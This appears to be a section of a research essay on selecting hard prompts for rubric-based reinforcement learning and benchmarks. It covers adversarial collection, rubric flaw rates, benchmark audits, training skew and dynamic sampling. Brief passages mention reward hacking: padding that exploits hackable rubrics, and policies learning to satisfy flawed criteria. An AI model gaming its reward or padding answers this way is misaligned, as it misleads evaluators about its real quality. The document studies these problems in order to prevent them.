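| Humanity's Last Exam | The tested models can't answer the question; on multiple choice, their average is worse than random guessing | 2,500 | 13.4% (o3-mini, text-only questions) |
| MultiChallenge | At least 3 of 6 named models fail | 273 | 41.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| AdvancedIF | The model in the conversation breaks an instruction in its last response | 1,645 | 77.9% (GPT-5) |
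| XpertBench | Experts aim for a low estimated pass rate, and a panel keeps tasks that challenge leading models; no numerical threshold | 1,346 | 66.2% (Claude Opus 4.6, on 245 tasks) |

The sets with the strictest rules have the lowest top scores, although they also differ in their tasks, scoring and date.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that would stump the models. About 13,000 questions did and went to reviewers with graduate degrees, and 2,500 entered the public set. Models still scored above zero on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a model sometimes guesses correctly on a second run.

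Sirdeshmukh and colleagues automated part of the attack. One language model planned a conversation, a second played a user trying to cause a mistake, and a third, drawn at random from the six models, responded. People then edited the drafts, which took an average of 74 minutes per conversation, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch. The editors had examples of unfair failures to avoid, and two more layers of reviewers checked their work. Each rubric has a single criterion. In one conversation, the user mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The criterion is whether the recipes avoid nuts.

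Under this acceptance rule, the six models together can't have passed more than half of the conversations when the editors checked them. In the later human evaluation, they passed about 23% on average. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the set is biased against these six. But seven open-weight models that had no part in the selection scored only 11% to 23%, so the conversations are hard for at least those models too, though they were mostly weaker.

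In AdvancedIF, a prompt qualified if one model broke one instruction, a lenient rule that may leave little headroom. He et al. count a response as a success only if it meets every criterion, and GPT-5 succeeded on 77.9% of prompts. The rubrics average about 7.5 criteria. If GPT-5 met each criterion independently with the same probability, that probability would be about 97%, because 0.967^7.5 ≈ 0.78. The usual score, which gives credit for each criterion met, would then be close to saturation, even though experts wrote the prompts to make a model fail. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), which uses part of AdvancedIF as a test, reports both the share of responses that meet every criterion and the share of all criteria met.

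XpertBench is a borderline case of adversarial collection. Its experts aim for tasks that models will fail, but they work from an estimated pass rate, so they can't adjust a prompt in response to what the model does. Liu and colleagues accept at most three prompts from each expert, which limits the influence of any one person's favourite trick. A panel then filters the prompts again for difficulty and for whether the task is typical and frequent in the profession. A language model drafts the rubric, experts rewrite it, and at least one other expert reviews each criterion. Headroom varies greatly by field, with GPT-5.4 scoring 84.7% on finance tasks and 42.8% on engineering and applied science.

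### Ambiguous prompts, quirks and gaps in knowledge

An acceptance rule records that a model failed, but the reason for the failure determines whether the prompt is useful.

**Ambiguity.** *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question in Humanity's Last Exam about how long a material lasts under repeated stress. The answer depends on a maximum number of cycles that the question doesn't give. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that picks it is marked wrong. A model can therefore raise its score on such a prompt without giving a better answer. In GRPO, if some responses assume 10 million and others 1 million, the prompt may produce a spread of scores that looks useful, but the policy will then learn the question writer's convention.

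He and colleagues tell writers to avoid ambiguous prompts and have the same person write the prompt and the rubric so that the two match. But a writer who knows what she meant may not notice another reading of the prompt. It is safer for the second expert to answer before seeing the reference answer or rubric. Wallace and colleagues did this by hiding the writer's label from the people who checked it. They discarded 37% of the statements aimed at the retrained model and 30% of those that workers wrote with no model present.

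Some ambiguous prompts belong in the set because users often leave out information. A good response may ask for the missing information or state an assumption. These prompts test that skill, provided that the rubric rewards it rather than one arbitrary reading of the prompt.

One worker in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues asked which number in the passage was one digit less than the largest number. The question has a checkable answer, but hardly anyone reading an encyclopedia article would ask it. Kaushik and colleagues had told workers not to write questions about the structure of the passage, and their checkers removed most, but not all, of them.

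Confirming that the answer is right doesn't show whether a user might plausibly send the prompt. Somebody has to judge that separately, as the XpertBench panel does. Prompt writers can also start from real text. In Dynabench's sentiment task, workers who edited sentences from real reviews produced more varied language than those who wrote from scratch. Kiela and colleagues also defend attention to the worst case, since a system in a critical role has to handle unusual inputs. That is a good reason to keep a strange prompt in a safety test, but a weak reason to treat it as representative of ordinary professional work.

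Humanity's Last Exam includes a question about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. The question distinguishes models that know the answer from models with a real gap in their knowledge, but it is much less useful for reinforcement learning. The policy can't discover anatomy by producing more responses, and if it occasionally guesses the right number, training rewards the guess. It makes more sense to supply the missing facts through other training data or a search tool.

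The nut allergy conversation is better suited to GRPO, because the model already has the information it needs and only has to use it. *RuACT* found many failures of this kind on medical prompts, where a model usually met a criterion once the prompt included that criterion.

### The argument that adversarial prompts restore headroom

The case for adversarial collection as a remedy for saturation depends on five claims:

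1. Experts can still write prompts on which a strong model fails.
2. The failures reflect shortcomings of the model, not chance or a faulty prompt.
3. The model that researchers want to train or test has the same shortcomings.
4. For training, its responses to a prompt differ in score.
5. Improving on these prompts also improves its answers to the prompts people normally send.

Failures become harder to find as models improve. Confirmed errors in Adversarial NLI fell by more than half after one round of retraining, and writers might eventually find no errors in a saturated model. But the Adversarial NLI writers were online workers without special training. Kiela and colleagues expected experts to become essential because they know things a model may not. The 13,000 questions that several leading models all failed to answer support this expectation, though those models are now old and the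 yield against current ones is probably lower.

A model can fail a prompt by chance. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 20% of its responses to every prompt of some kind. A writer who tries ten such prompts, with one response to each, has a 1 − 0.8^10 = 89% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the prompt she submits is no harder than the rest. Requiring failure in at least three of four responses lowers her chance over ten prompts to about 24%. Repeated sampling doesn't help when the prompt or reference answer is wrong, so the second expert is still necessary. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, used expert re-grading and found broken evaluations and near-saturation in leading physics benchmarks, so some of the apparent headroom in such tests isn't real.

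A prompt that defeats one model may be easy for another, as GPT-5's score on AdvancedIF suggests. Difficulty carries over to some extent, since Phang and colleagues found the adversarial sets harder for models that nobody had attacked. As with hard subsets, experts collecting prompts for a benchmark should use several unrelated models, whereas those collecting training prompts can attack the policy itself. Because the policy changes as it learns, a developer would need to repeat the collection. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, workers fooled the retrained model less and less often.

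A stricter acceptance rule makes the accepted prompts less likely to produce the score differences that GRPO needs. If a prompt has a single criterion that the policy meets 1% of the time, all 16 responses will fail in 85% of groups. If the policy meets it 20% of the time, all 16 will fail in only 3% of groups. A rule that demands repeated failure therefore suits a benchmark better than a training set. Rubrics with many criteria reduce the problem, because responses that all miss one criterion may still differ on others. A developer can also check each prompt for variation in the policy's scores, as with hard subsets.

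The claim about ordinary prompts has the weakest support. Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on successful attacks usually did worse on data from other sources, and Wallace and colleagues found a benefit only after many rounds and on familiar passages. Both studies trained small models on labelled answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller in reinforcement learning with rubrics. Rubric-based training by He and colleagues raised the AdvancedIF score of a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 6.7 points and also improved its performance on MultiChallenge. But their method included a specially trained rubric writer and grader, so it's unclear how much the adversarial prompts contributed to the gain. Until someone compares adversarial and ordinary prompts under the same rubric-based training, mixing the two, as Kiela and colleagues recommend, is the safer choice.

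## Flawed and disputed criteria among low-scoring items

Hard subsets and adversarial prompts both gather items on which models score low. Some of those low scores come from bad answers, and others from a wrong criterion or a grader that misjudges a good response. As models improve, they give fewer bad answers but the wrong criteria remain, so rubric errors account for a growing share of the low scores.

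### The flawed share of unmet criteria

Suppose experts write 1,000 criteria that each award points for a merit, and 60 of them (6%) are flawed in a way that keeps any good response from meeting them. One might require an outdated drug dose. A model that meets 60% of the 940 sound criteria misses 376 of them. It also misses the 60 flawed ones, so 14% of its 436 unmet criteria are flawed.

A stronger model that meets 95% of the sound criteria misses only 47 of them. It still misses all 60 flawed ones, which now make up 60 of 107, or 56%. In general,

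flawed share of unmet criteria = f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − m)]

where f is the flawed share of all criteria and m is the rate at which the model meets the sound ones. With f at 6%, the result is 24% for a model that meets 80% of the sound criteria and 86% for one that meets 99%. The enrichment ratio for flawed criteria rises from 2.3 for the weaker model in the example to 9.3 for the stronger one.

These figures assume that no response meets a flawed criterion. If the stronger model met half of the flawed criteria, they would make up 39% of its unmet criteria instead of 56%. If it met flawed criteria as often as sound ones, they would be no more common among its unmet criteria than among all criteria.

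Grading errors add to the problem. If the grader also wrongly rejects 5% of the sound criteria that a response meets, this adds 28 unmet criteria for the weaker model and 45 for the stronger one. Real shortcomings then make up 81% of the weaker model's unmet criteria, but only 31% of the stronger model's.

### Where the 6% comes from

The figure of about 6% comes from PRBench, the set of legal and financial conversations. At the end of that project, Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who hadn't written the task to mark each criterion "agree" or "disagree", according to whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. The experts also gave a short written reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

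A reviewer's disagreement doesn't prove that a criterion is flawed. The reviewer may be wrong, and two lawyers can reasonably differ about what is relevant. A criterion that a reviewer finds irrelevant may also be easy to meet, in which case it won't appear among the unmet ones.

Agreement doesn't prove that a criterion is sound, either. PRBench's rules required each criterion to cover one thing, but a criterion in its rubric about a bank's liquid assets gives 10 points for stating all four steps on a list and none for stating only three.

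At a flaw rate of 6%, flawed criteria would explain only a small part of the headroom on current hard subsets. The best model on PRBench earned about half the points, so roughly 12% of what it missed would be flawed. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-6 Astra misses more than 60% of the points. If 6% of all HealthBench criteria were flawed and all of them fell in the hard fifth of the conversations, they would make up about 30% of the criteria there, still less than half of what the model misses. If rubric errors are the main reason that scores on HealthBench Hard have stalled, the flaw rate must be much higher than 6%, or the grader must also make many mistakes.

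### How often physicians disagree

Experts can accept a criterion and still disagree about whether a response meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 pairings of a response with a criterion. At least two physicians judged each pairing, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. If every pairing had a right answer and all physicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, this much disagreement would mean each physician was wrong about 13% of the time.

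Physicians disagreed more often where responses did badly. They split on 38.5% of cases with an average pass rate below one half, compared with 1.9% of cases with a pass rate above 94%. Part of this gap arises because Borgohain and Mariathas calculated pass rates from the same judgments, and physicians who nearly all say yes can't disagree much. The relationship persisted when the researchers left each case out of its own pass rate, but it then explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

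Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case, so deleting a few bad criteria or dropping a few harsh physicians wouldn't settle most of these disputes. The choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. It is also rarely possible to tell from the data who was right, because 94.1% of cases had only two physicians and so had no majority when they disagreed.

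Disagreement caused by incomplete or ambiguous prompts is partly fixable. Physicians had separately labelled some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for prompts with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% for prompts where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. So a hard item isn't suspect just because doctors lack a settled answer to the question, but a prompt that leaves out information deserves a closer look unless the omission is deliberate.

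### RIFT and HealthBench Professional

RIFT, the rubric failure taxonomy, lists ways that rubrics go wrong. Experts developed it from their criticisms of 85 rubrics, over four rounds of revision (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*). Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied an early version with eight failure modes to HealthBench Professional. The last column of the table gives the expected effect of each failure mode on scores, based on its definition. Dixit and Hosseini tested this effect only for non-atomic criteria.

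| Failure mode | Problem | Expected effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | A criterion grades the wrong thing or is stricter than the prompt | Lowers them |
| Non-atomic | A criterion bundles several requirements | "All of" lowers them, "at least one of" raises them |
| Subjective | A criterion relies on a word like "clear" with no definition | Depends on the grader |
| Ungrounded | A criterion concerns a checkable fact, but the grader has no reference or procedure for checking it | Depends on the grader |
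| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | Hides failures |
| Hackable | Padding can earn a high score | Raises them |
| Redundant | Several criteria score the same thing | Magnifies one success or failure |
| Low-signal | Responses of different quality get similar scores | Narrows differences |

Selecting low-scoring items concentrates only the faults that lower scores. Hackable rubrics, for instance, are more likely to end up among the easy items.

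Physicians wrote and vetted all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of them as misaligned or rigid and 29.6% as non-atomic. Dixit and Hosseini repeated the analysis with four other models. Across all five, the share of criteria flagged as non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, the share of conversations flagged as having a hackable rubric from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share flagged as having a low-signal rubric from 12.4% to 89.7%. At least three of the five models flagged 55.9% of criteria as misaligned or rigid and 11.3% as non-atomic.

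The models also disagreed about which criteria were at fault, though they largely agreed when grading responses. Their average Cohen's kappa on faults was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the failure mode, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for grading.

The high rate of misaligned criteria is especially doubtful. Aich and colleagues introduced known faults into 60 expert-written rubrics from other benchmarks and had Claude Opus 4.8 identify the fault using a later version of RIFT. The model identified every misaligned rubric, but two thirds of the rubrics it labelled misaligned had a different fault or none. It labelled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, though some of these may have had real faults.

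Dixit and Hosseini then tested whether bundling changes scores, in an experiment they call split-and-regrade. They replaced each criterion that listed several requirements with one criterion per requirement and divided the points equally. The same grader then scored the same responses again. Suppose a 9-point criterion lists three requirements and a response meets one of them. If the criterion requires at least one, the response earns 9 points before the split and 3 after. If it requires all three, the response earns 0 before and 3 after. If the grader had become stricter or more lenient, scores on both kinds of criteria would move in the same direction.

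As predicted, splitting the criteria lowered scores on conversations with an "at least one" criterion and raised them on conversations with an "all of" criterion. The drop was 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on which models answered and graded, and the rise was 18.9 points. Across the whole benchmark, splitting both kinds of criteria lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking.

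Splitting criteria mostly raised scores on MentalHealthBench, a set of mental-health conversations, because about half of its "at least one" criteria are penalties. A response that commits one of several listed faults loses all the points before the split but only some of them after it.

These results don't show that the original scoring was wrong. A physician may have meant that any one of three drugs would do, and no clinicians judged which version of the scoring was better.

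The stable ranking is reassuring for comparing models, but less so for selecting prompts. The models are all graded on the same conversations, so a bundled criterion can push a conversation below the hard subset's cut-off without changing the order of the models. The risk is greater on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per conversation, so a response can lose half the points because of one bad criterion. One bad criterion matters much less on PRBench, which has about 18 per conversation.

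### Audits of tests with fixed answers

Researchers have audited hard items more thoroughly on tests with fixed answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a natural candidate for such an audit because Phan and colleagues rejected any question that the tested models answered correctly. FutureHouse, which builds AI for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer in full.

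*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 were wrong.

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the problem or the answer, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full exam. Errors in the exam therefore accounted for about 10 of the 67 percentage points between GPT-5.2's original score and a perfect one. The true figure may be a little lower, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair errors, which could have favoured the answers that models tend to give.

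These numbers also give a rough estimate of enrichment. Correction added 38.0 points on the corrected questions and 9.95 points overall, so the corrected questions must make up about 26% of the exam. Before correction, GPT-5.2 got 14% of them right and about 40% of the others. The corrected questions therefore account for 33% of its failures, an enrichment ratio of 1.3. The ratio is low because GPT-5.2 also failed most of the other questions, which limits enrichment under the formula above.

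The second test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of automated tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem before release. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% of the audited problems were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

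The enrichment ratio, which is the flaw rate among the 138 hard problems divided by the rate among all 500, is at most 3.6 by OpenAI's standard. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, and any flaws in the 362 unaudited problems would lower the ratio. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole set, which would imply a ratio between 6 and 12, but that estimate can't rest on the same standard as the audit. The 14% and 56% in the example are derived from an assumed flaw rate.

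Flawed items don't always stay unsolved. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the solutions or related material in training. Something similar could happen in rubric-based training. In GRPO, a flawed criterion has no influence while no response meets it. Once a few responses happen to meet it, GRPO rewards them, and the policy learns to satisfy the flawed criterion.

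### Reviewing only the selected items

The obvious remedy is to have a second expert review the items in the hard subset, which takes less work than reviewing everything. In the example with 1,000 criteria, the stronger model leaves 107 unmet, and checking those would be enough to find all 60 flawed ones. For the weaker model, the expert would have to check 436. The review therefore becomes more efficient as models improve and the need for it grows.

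Experts can't resolve every case, however. After Zhai and colleagues put Humanity's Last Exam through several stages of expert review, 689 questions, or 28% of the total, remained uncertain. Keeping such questions leaves errors in the set, but dropping them probably also removes some good, difficult ones.

A single extra reviewer may also miss flaws. The three experts who originally reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem missed many. For the later audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

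Reviewing only unmet criteria also biases scores upward. Suppose that the 1,000 criteria include 60 that are too strict for any response to meet and 60 that are so loose that every response meets them. A model that meets 60% of the 880 sound criteria also meets the 60 loose ones, for a total of 588, or 58.8%. This is close to 60% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If a review of the unmet criteria removes the 60 strict ones, the model's score rises to 588 ÷ 940 = 62.6%, because the loose criteria were met and so were never reviewed.

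Reviewers can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the criteria that the model met. Reviewers who don't know which criteria the model failed are also less likely to look for excuses for it. Because the same people apply the same standard to both groups, the results would directly measure how much more common flaws are among the hard items.

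## How selecting for difficulty skews the training distribution

Selecting hard prompts skews the training distribution away from the prompts people normally send, even when every rubric criterion is sound. A policy trained on these prompts gets more practice at some tasks than its users need and less at others.

### Measuring and correcting the skew

How much of the training set goes to one kind of prompt depends on how often people send it and how likely the developer is to select it:

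training share ∝ share of normal use × chance of selection

Suppose 10% of the prompts people send are hard, and a developer raises their share to 35% in the training set, the same 3.5-fold increase as in HealthBench Professional. Each hard prompt is then nearly five times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one.

Selecting for difficulty can change which habits training rewards. Suppose hard prompts make up 10% of normal use but 35% of the training set, and a habit of writing longer answers raises the score by 0.10 on hard prompts and lowers it by 0.04 on ordinary ones. In normal use, the habit lowers the average score by 0.90 × 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.026. On the training set, it raises the average by 0.35 × 0.10 − 0.65 × 0.04 = 0.009. Training for the highest average score would therefore teach the habit, and users would be worse off. GRPO rescales the scores on each prompt, so it would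 start to teach the habit at a different share of hard prompts. A policy that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart could learn a suitable length for each, and the skew would then do less harm.

The developer can correct the skew by giving each prompt a weight:

weight = share of normal use ÷ share of the training set

The weight is 0.10 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.29 for hard prompts and 0.90 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.38 for ordinary ones. In training, the developer multiplies each prompt's effect on the policy by its weight. Unequal weights make averages noisier, and the effective sample size measures by how much:

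effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

For 1,000 prompts, this is 1,000² ÷ (350 × 0.286² + 650 × 1.385²) ≈ 784, so the weighted set is about as informative as 784 randomly chosen prompts.

Full correction also undoes the emphasis that selection was meant to give. The 350 hard prompts have the influence of 100, so the developer needn't have collected the other 250. Full correction is reasonable for estimating how well a model would do in normal use, but rarely makes sense for training. One compromise uses the square roots of the weights, 0.53 for hard prompts and 1.18 for the rest. Hard prompts then carry about 20% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 91% of the full set.

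### What changes along with difficulty

Hard prompts also tend to cover different topics from easier ones. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. It labels 900 cases as low difficulty, 800 as medium and 800 as high. These labels are part of each case's curated description and don't come from model scores, but they do predict them. The average main score across 11 models was 28.5% on low-difficulty cases, 24.8% on medium and 18.0% on high.

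The table shows some of the topics and tasks that are overrepresented at each level, with their enrichment ratios.

| Difficulty label | Kind of case | Share of all cases | Share of cases with this label | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Patient education | 13.8% | 30.4% | 2.20 |
| Low | Ear, nose and throat, skin, eye and dental | 11.0% | 18.7% | 1.70 |
| Medium | Heart and lung medicine | 9.0% | 12.0% | 1.33 |
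| Medium | Treatment planning | 53.4% | 64.9% | 1.21 |
| High | Neurology and psychiatry | 10.2% | 21.6% | 2.13 |
| High | Medication instructions | 19.0% | 35.9% | 1.88 |

These ratios imply that about 274 of the 346 patient education cases are in the low group. A developer who trained only on the medium and high groups would have 72 such cases among 1,600, so their share would fall from 13.8% to 4.5%. By selecting for difficulty, the developer would also remove most of the practice at explaining things to patients.

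The skew relative to everyday medicine could be larger than these ratios, because they compare the hard cases with a pool that had already lost its easiest ones. Before finalizing the set, Zheng and colleagues had experts grade responses from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluded cases with combined scores above 50%. A developer who selected cases by the policy's own scores might find other topics overrepresented.

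Choosing hard cases also changes the mix of criteria, which tends to shift the reward towards clinical content and away from communication. Physicians gave complex cases more case-specific criteria and simpler cases more general criteria. Models met 60.2% of a small set of recurring criteria about communication, disclaimers and safety, compared with 38.8% of the case-specific clinical criteria.

### The useful band of difficulty

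A prompt can also be too hard to train on, because GRPO needs mixed groups, in which some responses meet a criterion and others don't. If each of eight responses independently meets a criterion with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all eight responses meet the criterion and that none does.

| Probability that a response meets the criterion | Chance of a mixed group |
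|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 99% |

A criterion that the policy almost never meets gives GRPO as little to learn from as a saturated one. The useful range of pass rates has no sharp cutoffs, but most of it lies between about 0.1 and 0.9.

Rubrics with many criteria make more prompts useful. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe expert-written rubrics with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt and a median of 19 in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. If a policy met each of 19 criteria independently 99% of the time, 78% of groups would contain at least one criterion that some responses met and others missed, compared with 8% for a single criterion. On hard prompts, as Mehta and colleagues point out, a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria still earns a higher reward than one that meets 15, although neither fully succeeds.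 When responses meet nearly every criterion, however, the remaining differences may be mostly occasional slips and grader errors, which GRPO magnifies.

GRPO's dependence on mixed groups skews training even without any deliberate selection. Suppose each prompt has one criterion, which the policy meets 20% of the time on hard prompts and 99% of the time on ordinary ones. If 10% of prompts are hard, they supply

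(0.10 × 0.832) ÷ (0.10 × 0.832 + 0.90 × 0.077) ≈ 54%

of the groups that affect the policy. Enriching the hard prompts to 35% of the set raises this to 85%. The correcting weights of 0.29 and 1.38 bring the figure back only to 54%, because they can't create differences in score on prompts that the policy has mastered. Some of this skew is harmless, since the policy doesn't need more practice at tasks it already does well. It becomes a problem if loose criteria are hiding poor answers, or if the policy gets worse at those tasks later.

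### Dynamic sampling

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this principle to fill each training batch. Their method, dynamic sampling, draws extra prompts, discards those whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and repeats until the batch is full. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with several changes to GRPO. Dynamic sampling, the last change added, raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The model wrote more responses per batch but needed fewer training steps, so total training time changed little.

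In the example above, only about 15% of groups from the original pool are mixed, so filling a batch with 512 mixed groups would take about 3,350 groups. If hard prompts were selected in advance, the enriched pool would need about 1,500, less than half as many.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling biases training towards a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts. This is true, but the discarded groups would have had no effect on the policy under plain GRPO either, so dynamic sampling mostly increases training on the prompts that already affected it. *Reinforce-Ada* instead proposes varying the number of responses by prompt. This can help a great deal on hard prompts. With a success rate of 1%, the chance of a mixed group rises from 8% with 8 responses to 47% with 64.

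Dynamic sampling has an advantage over a fixed hard subset because it keeps drawing from the whole pool. If the policy starts to fail on a prompt it used to answer correctly, its responses become mixed again and the prompt returns to training.

### Experiments with checkable answers

Most controlled comparisons of hard and easy training prompts use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. The results may not carry over to training with rubrics, but the experiments are much better controlled.

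Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a problem set a developer should train on if they can use only a tenth. They measured difficulty by having each model try every problem several times. They then trained separate copies of each model on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth near the median difficulty and a random tenth, all for the same number of steps. The table shows the gain in percentage points on the ordinary test set of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

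| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Every model did best when trained on the hardest tenth of the problems. The test problems were not selected for difficulty, so this result means the skew did no visible harm to average accuracy. But training on a random tenth came within 5 points for every model, and within about 1 point for Phi-4 and Llama. The paper's title fits the comparison with easy problems much better than the comparison with random ones.

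The useful band explains much of this result. For Qwen3-4B, responses were mixed in 34.1% of training steps on the hard problems and 3.7% on the easy ones. But it doesn't explain everything, because the medium problems produced more mixed groups than the random ones (24.5% versus 19.0%) and still led to a smaller gain. A random sample may help by covering more kinds of problem.

Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder competition questions. After training on the hard problems, the model solved 40.0% of these questions in at least one of eight attempts, up from 33.3%. That is a difference of one question, too small to show better performance on unfamiliar material.

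#### When hard problems are too hard

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, but it defines "hard" differently. In its experiments on two Qwen2.5-Math models, medium problems helped most, easy ones helped less but reliably, and hard ones, which the model had failed in all eight attempts, helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together even beat training on the full set. The hardest tenth of GSM8K was hard only relative to the rest of an easy set, and the models could still learn to solve many of those problems. Both experiments therefore support training on problems that the policy solves some of the time.

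Very hard problems can harm a model because GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success, even if it was a lucky guess. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. In one example from the same work, a model answered a geometry problem with a number and no reasoning, and received full reward because the number was right. Some of the hard problems improved the model when it trained on them alone, but many made it worse, sometimes worse than before training.

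*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that on problems where training produced little improvement, even correct responses contained much weaker reasoning than those on other problems. Rubrics could reduce the risk of rewarding weak reasoning by grading the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But a grader can also wrongly credit one response in eight, and GRPO would magnify that mistake too.

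*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) tested the effect of removing hard problems by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on either all five difficulty levels of a mathematics collection or only the easiest three. Training on the easier levels produced higher accuracy on Level 4 problems, 29.0% compared with 24.9%. Training on a random subset of the same size produced worse results than training on the full set, so the improvement didn't come from using less data. For a 3-billion-parameter model, however, removing the hard problems lowered Level 1 accuracy from 75.8% to 70.9%, so easier training data doesn't always protect performance on easy prompts.

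#### Forgetting easy problems

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of harm on ordinary prompts. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on hard problems, easy problems or a full mixture, and tested them on three standard sets. The table shows the percentage of problems each copy solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
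|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full mixture | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

After 512 training steps, the model trained on hard problems had retained more of the range of problems it could solve than models trained on easy problems or the full mixture. Nguyen and colleagues then continued the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps. The model kept improving on problems it had never solved, but it gradually forgot easier ones, and its average accuracy on MATH-500 tended to fall. A developer who looked only at a hard subset would have seen steady progress and missed these losses.

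Solving a problem once in 128 attempts is a lenient standard, and it doesn't measure the average quality of an answer. So the table doesn't show that training on hard problems is best for a user who asks each question once.

Some forgetting happens without any selection for difficulty. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), a model answered 700 test questions 64 times each before and after ordinary GRPO training. Its accuracy fell on 13.0% of the questions, compared with 10.0% under a method designed to preserve earlier abilities. These percentages include small drops, some of which must be due to chance. But of the 292 questions that the model had answered correctly up to half of the time before training, it never answered 32 correctly afterward.

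#### Mixed and easy training data

Direct evidence about mixing difficulties is less clear. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares training on easy problems with training on a mixture of difficulties. When the model learned by imitating its own correct answers, the mixture improved results by 3.7 percentage points. The gain under GRPO was 4.4 points, but results varied widely between runs, and on problems from other sources the mixture did 3.0 points worse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes an unresolved debate over whether easy or hard training data transfers better, and notes that many studies divide problems only into easy and hard. The conflicting results above show why this division is too coarse, since "hard" can mean a problem the model solves half the time or one it never solves.

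### Experiments with rubrics

The evidence from rubric-based training is thinner. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside HealthBench Hard and then tested it on the 1,000 hard ones. Its score rose from 0.147 to 0.446 when a fixed copy of the original model graded the training responses, and to 0.500 when the model being trained graded its own. GPT-4.1 graded the final tests in both cases.

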